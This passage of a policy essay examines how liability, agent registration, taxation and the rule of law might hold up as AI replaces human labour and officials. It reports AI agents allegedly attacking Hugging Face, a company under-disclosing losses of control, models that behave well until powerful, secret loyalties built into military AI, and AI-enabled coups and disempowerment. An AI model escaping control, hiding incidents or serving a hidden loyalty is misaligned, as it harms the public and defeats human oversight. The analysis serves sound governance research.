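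This is the best answer yet to the judgment-proof problem, but existing American law would block much of it. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. With $50 million of ordinary damages, that suggests a limit of about $450 million, less than a twentieth of what the calculation requires. The Court has let judges consider the harm that conduct was likely to cause as well as the harm it caused, so Weil could argue for more, though probably not for 200 times the ordinary damages. California also forbids insurers from covering punitive damages, so its law would have to change before compulsory insurance could work there.

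Insurers may not want to cover advanced AI. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but they have no comparable record for advanced AI. Car accidents are also mostly independent, whereas one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Supporters of compulsory insurance can reply that if no insurer will accept a risk at any price, the developer shouldn't impose it on everybody else for free. That is reasonable, but legislators should then debate the insurance requirement as a ban, because it would have that effect.

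Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American reactor operators have to carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and in exchange Congress limited the operators' liability to roughly that amount. The arrangement pays victims of a moderate accident, but it gives operators no financial reason to care how far the damage from an accident might exceed $16 billion.

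Proving the risk would be even harder, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Competent experts disagree about AI risks by a factor of 100. In the example, raising the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would multiply the punitive damages by the same factor, to $1 trillion.

Large awards for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. It did not face a $10 billion penalty for each one, which would have given it more reason to hide them. Weil's method would therefore need reporting duties, outside inspections and protection for employees who speak up. The method also cannot make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe if no smaller accident comes first. The worst case would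 be an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise.

### Which agent did it, and who answers for it?

According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion and said it suspected an AI agent, and OpenAI announced the following week that its models were responsible. If the agents had belonged to a company that kept quiet, or to someone running a downloaded model on rented computers, Hugging Face might have been unable to identify anyone to sue, even with a detailed record of the attack.

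The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think identifying AI agents will be the main obstacle to governing them. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, they explain that agents have no lasting body, can copy themselves instantly and can combine with agents from other labs. One task may involve dozens of copies, some of which exist for only seconds. Courts therefore need what the three call thin identity, which links an agent's conduct to the user, lab or cloud provider behind it. Courts also need thick identity, which distinguishes one agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose goals led to the harm, since punishing Claude would not deter another company's model.

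Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would be listed in a public register, and the government would issue it a digital key, which agents would use to prove that they act for the company and to spend its money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib assume that agents need resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals are. An agent that controls an A-corp's key would then be careful about sharing it, because a badly behaved subagent could get the company's assets confiscated. They expect A-corps whose agents work at cross purposes to run out of money and disappear, which would leave those with coherent goals. (Goldstein and Salib have also argued that giving AI systems such rights could make conflict with humans less likely.)

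The register and keys would be useful even if the rest of the theory is wrong. The deterrence claim is more speculative, because it depends on agents being unable to get resources any other way. California alleges that OpenAI's agents misused other people's computers before they attacked Hugging Face. An A-corp with $10,000 in its account is also as judgment-proof as any other small company. If its owners have limited liability, somebody could set up a thousand of them and lose very little when one causes a disaster. A-corps would therefore need minimum capital or compulsory insurance, which brings back the difficulties with Weil's proposal.

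Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. For two thousand years, lawmakers have given legal personality to things that aren't human, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. This worked because human officeholders acted for them, and the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge. Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and strict liability, on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, and finds that each fails because there is nobody to hold liable. Making the agent a legal person would give courts a named defendant, but no representative, no assets and no way to stop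 the agent.

On 29 May, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run by AI agents, which is close to what Rajagopalan warns about. The companies would have to declare their automation and pay for harm their agents caused, but the bill contains no register of keys or human owners. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support the general idea but object, much as Rajagopalan would, that victims could not work out which company to sue. The main disagreement is over whether penalties on the AI-run company itself would change how its agents behave. Nobody has tested that, and holding a known human responsible does not depend on the answer.

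Rajagopalan would instead copy the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Agents would need registration, an identifier that others can verify, proof that someone can pay for the harm they cause, records of their history, and a way to suspend them. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, draw on medieval English rules on animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. A dangerous system with an owner is like a pit bull, and one without an owner is like a wolf, which medieval communities tried to eliminate. The Hugging Face attack is closer to the pit bull than to the wolf, as Farrar presents it, because a single company had built and deployed the agents, had billions of dollars and admitted that the agents were its own. This is close to the easiest case for identifying who is responsible, but a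 claimant would still face serious arguments over intent, carelessness and loss.

Registration is much harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. A developer who releases such a model may have no record of who is running it and no way to recall it. The same week that OpenAI disclosed the attack, a large group of technology companies signed a letter arguing that powerful open-weight models were essential for competition and security. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* argues that this position contradicts the demand that somebody be liable for what agents do.

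Governments could require cloud companies, banks and payment firms to refuse unregistered agents, much as banks must already check their customers' identities, without regulating the models themselves. This would probably work for agents that trade, hire people or rent computers openly, which are the agents most likely to cause ordinary commercial disputes. It would be much less effective against an agent that runs on stolen computing power and never needs a bank account.

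## Could governments still collect taxes?

Tax authorities need to identify and collect from millions of people every month, whereas a court has to find a defendant with money only after something has gone wrong. Rich countries collect much of their tax from wages, because employers know what they pay each worker and can withhold the tax. If AI systems did most of the work, countries might produce far more, but a much smaller share of the income would be paid as wages.

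### How much revenue comes from wages

Taxes averaged a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024 across the 38 mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) breaks the revenue down for 2023, the latest year with final figures.

| Share of tax revenue, 2023 | OECD average | United States | Germany | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
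| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% | 26.4% | 9.3% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% | 38.4% | 5.6% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | 11.3% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Taxes on goods and services | 31.3% | 16.6% | 26.7% | 54.2% |

People also pay income tax on pensions, investments and self-employment. In a separate chapter covering 29 countries, the OECD (2025) found that wages were the largest source of income tax in all 29 and supplied more than 60 per cent of it in 24. If wages supply about 70 per cent on average, they account for roughly 17 of the 23.7 percentage points shown for income tax in the table. Adding social security contributions, which employers and workers pay mostly on wages, brings the total to about 42 per cent of all revenue.

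Even this understates how much tax revenue depends on wages, because most people also pay taxes on goods and services out of their wages. Low- and middle-income countries get more than half their revenue from such taxes on average, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. A fall in wages would reduce this revenue too, because shoppers in these countries mostly live on what they earn, so the countries are more exposed than they look in comparison with Germany.

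### Why wages are easy to tax

The best evidence on why people pay taxes comes from an experiment that Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues ran with the Danish tax authority and reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

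The working-paper version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* puts evasion at 0.3 per cent for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, reported to the state, and at 37 per cent for income that people reported themselves. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so overall evasion was about 2 per cent. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, almost all of which was already declared.

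People were audited at random, but their kinds of income were not random, and people who like to hide money may choose to work for themselves. Still, the American tax authority finds a similar pattern, estimating that people fail to report about 1 per cent of wages but 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports or withholds tax from.

Wages are hard to hide partly because employers deduct them from taxable profit and so want to report all of them, even if workers might like to report less. A company that replaces 1,000 clerks with AI agents on its own computers pays no wages for that work, and no outsider reports the work's value to the state. The gain appears in the company's profit, which the company calculates itself.

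If half of all income were self-reported, and people evaded tax on it at the Danish rate, overall evasion would rise from 2 to about 19 per cent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because banks already report interest and dividends, and listed companies have auditors and shareholders who want them to report high profits. But there is far more room to argue about the size of a company's profits than about the wages on a payslip.

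### When labour's share falls

Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of labour income and 15 per cent of capital income, and labour receives 60 per cent of output. It collects 18 per cent of output from labour and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, it collects 6 from labour and 12 from capital, or 18 in total.

| Labour's share of output | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total revenue, share of output | Growth in output that keeps revenue constant |
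|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 6% | 24% | None |
| 40% | 12% | 9% | 21% | 14% |
| 20% | 6% | 12% | 18% | 33% |
| 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% | 60% |

Total revenue therefore still rises if output grows by more than a third while labour's share falls to 20 per cent. Output grows by a third in about ten years at 3 per cent a year, and in about three years at 10 per cent. Transformative AI would probably bring more growth than that, so governments need not end up poorer.

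But the demands on governments would also grow. If output rises by a third, total wages fall from 60 to about 27 per cent of the old output, while the government still collects 24 per cent of the old output and must support everyone who lost pay. Raising the tax rate on capital from 15 to 22.5 per cent would restore revenue to 24 per cent of the new output, if the owners of capital stayed in the country and paid the tax.

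Taxing the remaining wages more heavily would not work for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a government can raise from wages, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of output and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, and 18 per cent when it is 20 per cent. Reaching that 18 per cent would take a tax rate of 91 per cent. (Anton Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as Korinek, in *Public finance in the age of AI*, discloses. Anthropic had no say in the analysis.)

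### Taxing what people spend

As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. With a 25 per cent tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, whether the buyer earned the $100 or inherited it. The tax therefore reaches people who live off AI shares without discouraging them from investing. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could replace all its current taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent.

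Value added tax (VAT), which most rich countries already have, also generates its own third-party reports. A bakery that buys an oven can reclaim the VAT only with an invoice from the seller, so the bakery's claim exposes a seller who hides the sale. This check doesn't cover the final sale, because a customer who buys bread cannot reclaim the VAT. A higher rate gives the baker more reason to hide that sale.

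Consumption taxes also miss income that nobody consumes. The owners of a few AI companies could become so rich that they reinvest nearly everything, or AI systems could direct most resources to their own purposes. For that stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI's capital directly, and they compare setting the rate to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree.

In one model, an AI entity owns all the capital, and people live on what the government takes from it. If the government takes a fraction τ of the capital each year, consumption in year *t* is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^t. A higher τ gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. If β is the weight people give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the best rate is τ = 1 − β. With β at 0.96, that is 4 per cent a year. If each doubling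 adds less wellbeing than the last, and capital grows by 20 per cent a year, the best rate is about 11 per cent.

Even these low rates may be hard to collect. The model's most doubtful assumption is that an AI entity that owns every machine in the economy will pay whatever the government demands.

### What each new tax would require

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reviews many other taxes on AI that economists have proposed. Each works only if officials can observe what they are taxing and force somebody to pay.

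| Tax on | What officials must observe | Who could move or hide it | Who would have to be coerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The number, type and location of chips | Owners who build abroad or buy smuggled chips | Data-centre operators and chip makers |
| AI services | Sales, or the amount of text processed | Foreign providers, and anyone running an open model privately | AI providers and payment firms |
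| Land | Who owns a site and what it is worth without buildings | Nobody can move it, but owners can use shell companies | Landowners, who could lose the site |
| Consumption | Sales to final customers | Shops with unrecorded sales, and people who spend abroad | Shops and online sellers |
| Company shares | Who owns the company, and what it transfers to affiliates | Founders who reincorporate or move assets elsewhere | Directors, who issue shares and pay dividends |

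A tax on chips would be easier to define than a tax on robots. Sceptics quoted in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argue that robot taxes are hard to define and administer, since someone must decide which machines count as robots. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so officials could start from the makers' sales records. But those records would not show later resales, including the smuggling of chips into China. A company can also rent chips in another country, and its own government then sees only a payment for services.

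Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep compute taxes for the later stage, because a tax on chips used in production discourages useful investment. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find a reason to start sooner, since in their model taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs.

Some proposals would tax tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, and *Position* (2026) urges researchers to make this a priority. An AI provider can count its tokens exactly, but often nobody else can, so the counts would be self-reported, like the self-reported income in the Danish experiment. A fixed charge per token would also give providers a reason to fit more text into each token, since doubling the amount would halve the tax on a given document. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids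 this problem, and Korinek and Lockwood would collect such a tax from final customers through VAT.

Land is the easiest thing on the list to tax, but it would probably raise the least revenue. Officials can look up the owner in a register and sell the site if the tax isn't paid. Suppose bare land worth $10 million holds a data centre that earns $300 million a year. A 5 per cent annual tax on the land raises $500,000, less than 0.2 per cent of those earnings. Korinek and Lockwood expect other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum and satellite orbits, to become more valuable and so more worth taxing. They accept that officials often struggle to tell gains of this kind from an ordinary return on investment.

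Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a tax that generative AI firms would pay in shares, so no one would need to estimate future profits. For example, a company with 95 million shares would issue 5 million more to the state, which would then own 5 per cent. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the stake is worth $50 billion. If the company grows to $20 trillion, the stake is worth $1 trillion without any new tax law. Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings partly as insurance, because they pay most if AI replaces most workers.

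Governments could also acquire shares now, while companies still want things from them. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. But a shareholder gets paid only if directors declare dividends and don't move the business into another company, and only a court can hold directors to their duties. Public shares therefore depend on the legal system as much as private ones do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues more broadly, in the first post of the series *Classical Liberal AGI*, that humanity's whole stake in a future run on AI labour depends on laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

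### Competition between countries

For decades, governments have competed for companies by cutting corporate tax rates, but this has not destroyed the revenue. The average rate fell from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.7 per cent in 2019 and has barely moved since, according to RegFollower. Yet corporate tax's average share of all tax revenue across 135 countries and territories rose from 12.3 per cent in 2000 to 17.3 per cent in 2023, according to OECD figures reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

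AI companies can move profits between countries unusually easily because their most valuable property is software and know-how. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country with a 25 per cent tax rate. It sells the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 per cent rate, then pays that subsidiary $80 million a year to use them. Its total tax falls from $25 million to $9 million without it moving any computers. Faivre and Cen, cited in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), think this weakness in corporate income tax is a reason to tax activity or exceptional profits instead.

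The global minimum tax, which countries began applying in 2024, should raise that bill to $17 million. The tax covers multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million and tops up their tax to 15 per cent wherever they book profits. The country where the profit is booked may collect the top-up. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

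In January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to weaken this arrangement for American companies. Groups with US parents can opt out of both back-up charges for financial years starting in 2026 or later, according to Baker McKenzie's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package Released* (2026). Only the United States qualified at the time, according to the accounting network RSM. Countries are still writing the change into national law. Sweden's parliament adopted it on 25 November, and an Austrian bill had just passed committee, according to OECD Pillars' *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026).

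The minimum tax still raises substantial revenue. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland, long a favourite of American technology companies, expects €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term. But the opt-out gives low-tax countries less reason to collect it. Previously, if a country waived the top-up, another government collected the money instead. Now a waiver can lower an American AI company's total tax bill. The main limit on that saving is the United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits, which is a little under 15 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026) calls the agreement a pragmatic attempt to preserve the system, but one that exposes its weak points.

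### Could the data centres leave?

Data centres are much harder to move than profits. A large one costs billions of dollars and needs as much electricity as a city, so its owner cannot move it abroad when a tax goes up. Taxing data centres also restores a form of third-party reporting, because the power company knows how much electricity each site uses and the chip maker knows what the owner bought. A government could tax electricity use at the site without having to trust the owner's accounts.

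But this protects only the tax on what companies have already built. Suppose a country hosts all of a company's computing capacity, and the company responds to a new tax by building every new data centre abroad. If its capacity doubles every year, the country will host an eighth of the total after three years. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, and their owners can install the replacements abroad.

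Patel worries about an "AI Somalia", a country with minimal taxes and no controls on AI that becomes the centre of explosive growth. He thinks other countries can prevent this by keeping their taxes and rules moderate. An AI-run company could build its own factories in the desert, but it would grow much faster by leasing factories and buying electricity from people who already have them. Patel estimates that Americans with six-figure incomes give about 20 per cent of their income to the elderly through taxes. They put up with this because leaving would cost them more, but many would leave if the share were 99 per cent.

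Patel's argument is persuasive for the early years, when AI companies would need power stations, ports and customers that only established economies could offer. It is less persuasive for later years, because a company that had built its own factories would lose less by leaving. Patel also assumes that governments would share the revenue with their citizens, but a state that did not need its citizens might have little reason to do so.

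### AI for the tax authorities

Tax authorities can use AI too. France's tax authority used image-recognition software on aerial photographs to find swimming pools that homeowners had not declared for property tax. By 2022, a trial in nine of the country's administrative departments had found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax. An early version of the software had an error rate of about 30 per cent and sometimes mistook solar panels for pools.

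Choosing whom to audit matters more. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (2022), Marco Battaglini and colleagues trained a model on the tax returns and past audits of Italian sole traders, whose income is mostly self-reported. They estimated that auditors would detect up to 38 per cent more evasion if the least productive 10 per cent of audits were replaced with ones the model chose.

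In a field experiment in Senegal, reported by Pierre Bachas and colleagues in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025), inspectors chose half of a year's tax audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the rest. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's audits, and those audits detected 89 per cent less evasion than the ones inspectors chose. The formula was much simpler than the Italian model and had poorer data, but Bachas and colleagues estimated that machine learning would have done only moderately better than the inspectors. Senegal's result also comes from real audits, whereas Italy's is an estimate of what would have happened.

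All three projects used software far less capable than current models, which can read a company's contracts in addition to scoring its tax return. Cheaper audits should increase what people declare, as the threatening letters did in Denmark. They will probably help less with a multinational AI company, because the dispute is often over the fair price for using its model, and the company will use capable AI to defend its answer and look for new tax shelters.

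Governments also have to collect the tax that auditors find is owed. In the Italian estimate, detected evasion rose by up to 38 per cent, but the money taxpayers paid back rose by only 29 per cent.

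## Would governments and companies still obey the law if they no longer needed people?

A government that could raise money without its citizens' cooperation might also be able to ignore its own courts, which command no army. On 24 July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his White House conversations. Nixon commanded the armed forces, but he announced that evening that he would comply. The tapes showed that he had tried to obstruct the investigation of the Watergate burglary, and he resigned two weeks after the ruling. He obeyed because defiance would probably have ended his presidency too. Congress was already moving to impeach him, and defying the Court would have cost him most of his remaining support.

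### A ruler and two groups of citizens

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats this kind of obedience as the result of coordination among citizens. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can respect both groups' rights or violate those of one or both. Each group then resists or gives in, without knowing what the other will do. The ruler falls only if both resist.

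The numbers here are illustrative, but the game has the same structure as Weingast's. Each group has a payoff of 8 if the ruler respects its rights. If the ruler violates them, the group loses 6, of which the ruler gains 3 and the rest is wasted. A group that resists loses 1. The ruler gets 4 from governing lawfully and 0 after losing office.

| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler respects both groups' rights | 4 | 8 | 8 |
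| Ruler violates B's rights, and both groups give in | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Ruler violates B's rights, and only B resists | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Ruler violates B's rights, and both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

B resists if it expects A to help, because it then gets 7 instead of the 2 it gets by giving in. Otherwise it gives in, because resisting alone leaves it with only 1. But in a single round A has no reason to help, since it gets 8 by staying out and 7 by helping. The ruler can therefore mistreat one group without being stopped.

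If the game repeats every year, A has more at stake. Suppose that when A abandons B, B never helps A again, and the ruler violates A's rights every year from then on. A saves 1 now and loses 6 in each later year. If A values each year's payoff at δ times the previous year's, it does better by helping when

1 ≤ 6δ / (1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least 1/7. Almost everybody is that patient. Limits on the ruler can therefore hold without anyone above the ruler to enforce them, provided that each group expects the other to resist. If each expects the other to stay out, both will give in, and they will both have guessed correctly.

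Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the 1680s Charles II and then James II rewrote the charters of English towns to keep their Whig opponents out of Parliament, and the rival Tories went along with it. When James used the same method against the Tories, the two parties combined, and in 1688 he lost his throne. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could not do, so both parties knew when to resist. Elections can give a similar signal, because everybody can see a government cancel one. By contrast, Fearon (2006) points out in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that each citizen sees only part of how a government performs, which makes it hard to know when others are ready to rebel.

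*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends this reasoning to law in general. In the model, a seller can cheat two buyers, and only a boycott by both hurts enough to stop the seller. The buyers have different private views of what counts as cheating, so each needs to know which acts the other will punish. A public institution that classifies acts as lawful or unlawful solves this problem, even without police.

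Hadfield and Weingast derive from this a list of requirements much like Fuller's. Clarity and stability matter, for example, because a buyer will not join a boycott unless confident that the other buyer reads the rules the same way. The rules must also protect both buyers, since a buyer has no reason to enforce rules that don't cover their own complaints. But a footnote limits this requirement to "those who are essential to making enforcement effective". Hadfield and Weingast were not writing about AI, but if machines enforced the rules, the rules could work without protecting ordinary people.

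Even dictators need supporters. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader is tempted to break costly promises to the people who put him in power. Supporters who foresee this will not fight for him, so he does better with a council where they would all learn of a broken promise and could remove him. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015) reach a related result in *Guarding the Guardians*, where rulers who share power can commit themselves to respecting rights because more people gain from the existing order and want to defend it. Once in office, though, these rulers would prefer to share less power.

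### When resistance stops hurting the ruler

Now suppose that AI systems do the work that produces the ruler's revenue and operate the weapons that protect the ruler. The two groups can still strike and march, but even when they act together, the disruption reduces the ruler's payoff by only 0.5. A ruler who violates both groups' rights gets 10 if they give in and 9.5 if they both resist, compared with 4 from governing lawfully. Each group gets 2 from giving in and 1 from resisting, whatever the other does.

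The lawful outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The ruler takes from both groups, and both give in. Neither repeating the game nor improving coordination restores the lawful outcome, because the worst the groups can do still leaves the ruler with 9.5 a year.

Before that point, a country would probably go through a period when resistance sometimes worked. Let *p* be the chance that joint resistance removes the ruler. In a single round, a ruler who violates both groups' rights and expects both to resist gets 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 4 if *p* is below 60 per cent. A group that expects the other to resist gets 1 + 6*p* on average from resisting and 2 from giving in, so it resists if *p* is above about 17 per cent.

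| Chance that joint resistance succeeds | What the ruler does | What the groups do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | Respects their rights | Would resist a violation |
| 17% to 60% | Violates their rights | Resist, if each expects the other to |
| Below 17% | Violates their rights | Give in |

When a joint revolt has a 17 to 60 per cent chance of success, the ruler risks violating the groups' rights and the groups fight back, so the transition could be more violent than the period after it. But there might be no fight if AI surveillance also made resistance more dangerous. If resisting cost 4 instead of 1, the groups would give in whenever their chance of success was below 67 per cent. The ruler could then safely violate their rights even when a joint revolt would probably have succeeded.

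The model assumes a single ruler who needs nobody, but at first a government that relied on AI would still need chip makers, data-centre operators and the developers of its models. These groups could insist on reliable courts for their own contracts and property. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes elites in this position, who have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among themselves. Law could therefore survive among the owners of AI after it had stopped protecting everyone else, much as German courts in the 1930s went on enforcing contracts.

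Economic value alone does not earn people legal protection. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. Enslaved people produced much of the country's most valuable export, but their owners could take their labour by force. In the model, people gain legal protection only if they can withhold something the ruler needs and cannot seize.

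### How states might stop depending on citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen without a coup or a rebellion by AI. The title refers to people losing influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces the people these systems depended on. Citizens influence a state openly by voting, but they also have influence because the state depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence "because we have never seen its absence".

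One argument is that AI could take over three roles that citizens now fill: funding the state, serving in its police and armies, and running its legal system. Tax revenue would come increasingly from AI, giving governments less reason to educate people or keep them productive. Police and armies currently cannot do too much harm to the population they recruit from, and their members can refuse orders, but automated forces would weaken both checks. In the legal system, AI could draft and interpret rules so complicated that citizens could not use them without AI help.

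Kulveit and colleagues argue that giving everyone an income from AI profits would not restore people's influence. It would make citizens depend on the state for money while the state depended less on them. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

Governments would have reasons to replace soldiers and officials with AI step by step. A country that kept people in its army and ministries might fall behind rivals that did not. AI administrators would also be cheaper, and less likely than human officials to take bribes or build their own power bases. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how much automation it would take before governments no longer needed people, or how long that would take. Its argument also depends heavily on competition. If a few countries were far ahead of the rest, they could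 keep people in important posts without falling behind.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) similarly argues that governments and companies that earn their money from AI would lose their reason to invest in people, and that ordinary people would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. The name refers to the "resource curse", the idea that governments with oil money neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, and want control of AI spread widely, so that people stay valuable for longer.

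A coup could happen much faster, because plotters would not have to wait for AI to transform the economy. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that requirement. Heads of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Somebody at an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that the government later uses in its armed forces. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The second is especially hard to guard against, because the army could buy the systems lawfully and everyone could believe that they obeyed the constitution.

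These arguments all predict a state that is too strong. Bullock and colleagues think that AI could also push a country out of the other side of the narrow corridor, where the state is too weak. They call the two outcomes a "despotic Leviathan", which watches and controls its citizens, and an "absent Leviathan", which has lost authority to companies or other groups with powerful AI. Both could start with an ordinary government agency deciding whether to automate the judgments that caseworkers now make. If it does, it can apply its rules more consistently, but it loses employees who might object to a bad order. If it doesn't, companies with better AI may outmatch it.

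### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Officials have sometimes stopped an unlawful seizure of power by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 a paramilitary brigade occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants would not take his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers held a general strike. Kapp fled after four days. But refusal had also helped him, because army commanders had declined to defend the elected government when his troops arrived.

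In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Enough legislators got into the building to vote down the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

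Successful refusals to carry out orders are better known than failed ones. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced and imprisoned him, and his troops took part in the massacre in June. Refusal can still matter when it fails to stop an order. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was seeking the White House tapes. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, but the third in line carried out the order. The resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, who won the Supreme Court case over the tapes.

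A simple calculation shows how much replacements can help a ruler get an illegal order carried out. Suppose the order needs 20 people, each of whom independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the ruler has one replacement ready for each post, and replacements are equally likely to refuse, the order fails at a post only if both people refuse. The chance that it is carried out then rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Replacing 18 of the 20 people with obedient machines has almost the same effect, because the remaining two people will both obey 81 per cent of the time.

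People deciding whether to obey an order watch what others do. Officials in Berlin found it easier to refuse Kapp because so many others were refusing, and a conscript is more likely to fire if everybody else does. An army of identical AI systems would behave much more uniformly. They might all refuse illegal orders if developers had designed them to, which would be a stronger check than soldiers have ever provided, but otherwise they would all obey.

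### Companies that outgrow their regulators

A company that openly breaks the law risks losing the employees, customers and banks it depends on, much as Hadfield and Weingast's seller risks a boycott. AI could weaken that threat too. If a company sells mostly to other AI-run companies, a consumer boycott will barely affect it.

Even a very rich company usually lacks an army, and the police can cut off the electricity to its data centres. To escape the law altogether, a company would need force of its own or a government unwilling to act against it.

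The second is more likely, at least at first. Suppose one AI company pays 30 per cent of a country's taxes and also runs its tax authority and air defences. A regulator could still fine it, but shutting it down would do more damage to the government than most violations could. Even in 2026, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove a single supplier's AI. A company would also not need to break laws that it could change. Kulveit and colleagues say that companies can use their wealth to change the law, and compare this with the tobacco industry's decades of influence over public policy and opinion.

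Parliament could regulate the East India Company, a private British trading company with its own army, because the company needed things that only Britain could provide. After its army defeated the Mughal emperor's forces in 1764, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and no Indian court could restrain it there. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers. But it needed Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years, and in 1772 it ran short of cash and asked the government for help. The next year, the government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament placed its administration under closer supervision. In 1858, after a huge rebellion, Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown.

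An AI company that needed no loans, charters or foreign markets would be in the position the East India Company had in Bengal. In Bullock and colleagues' terms, this would be an absent Leviathan, although the company could end up running a despotic Leviathan.

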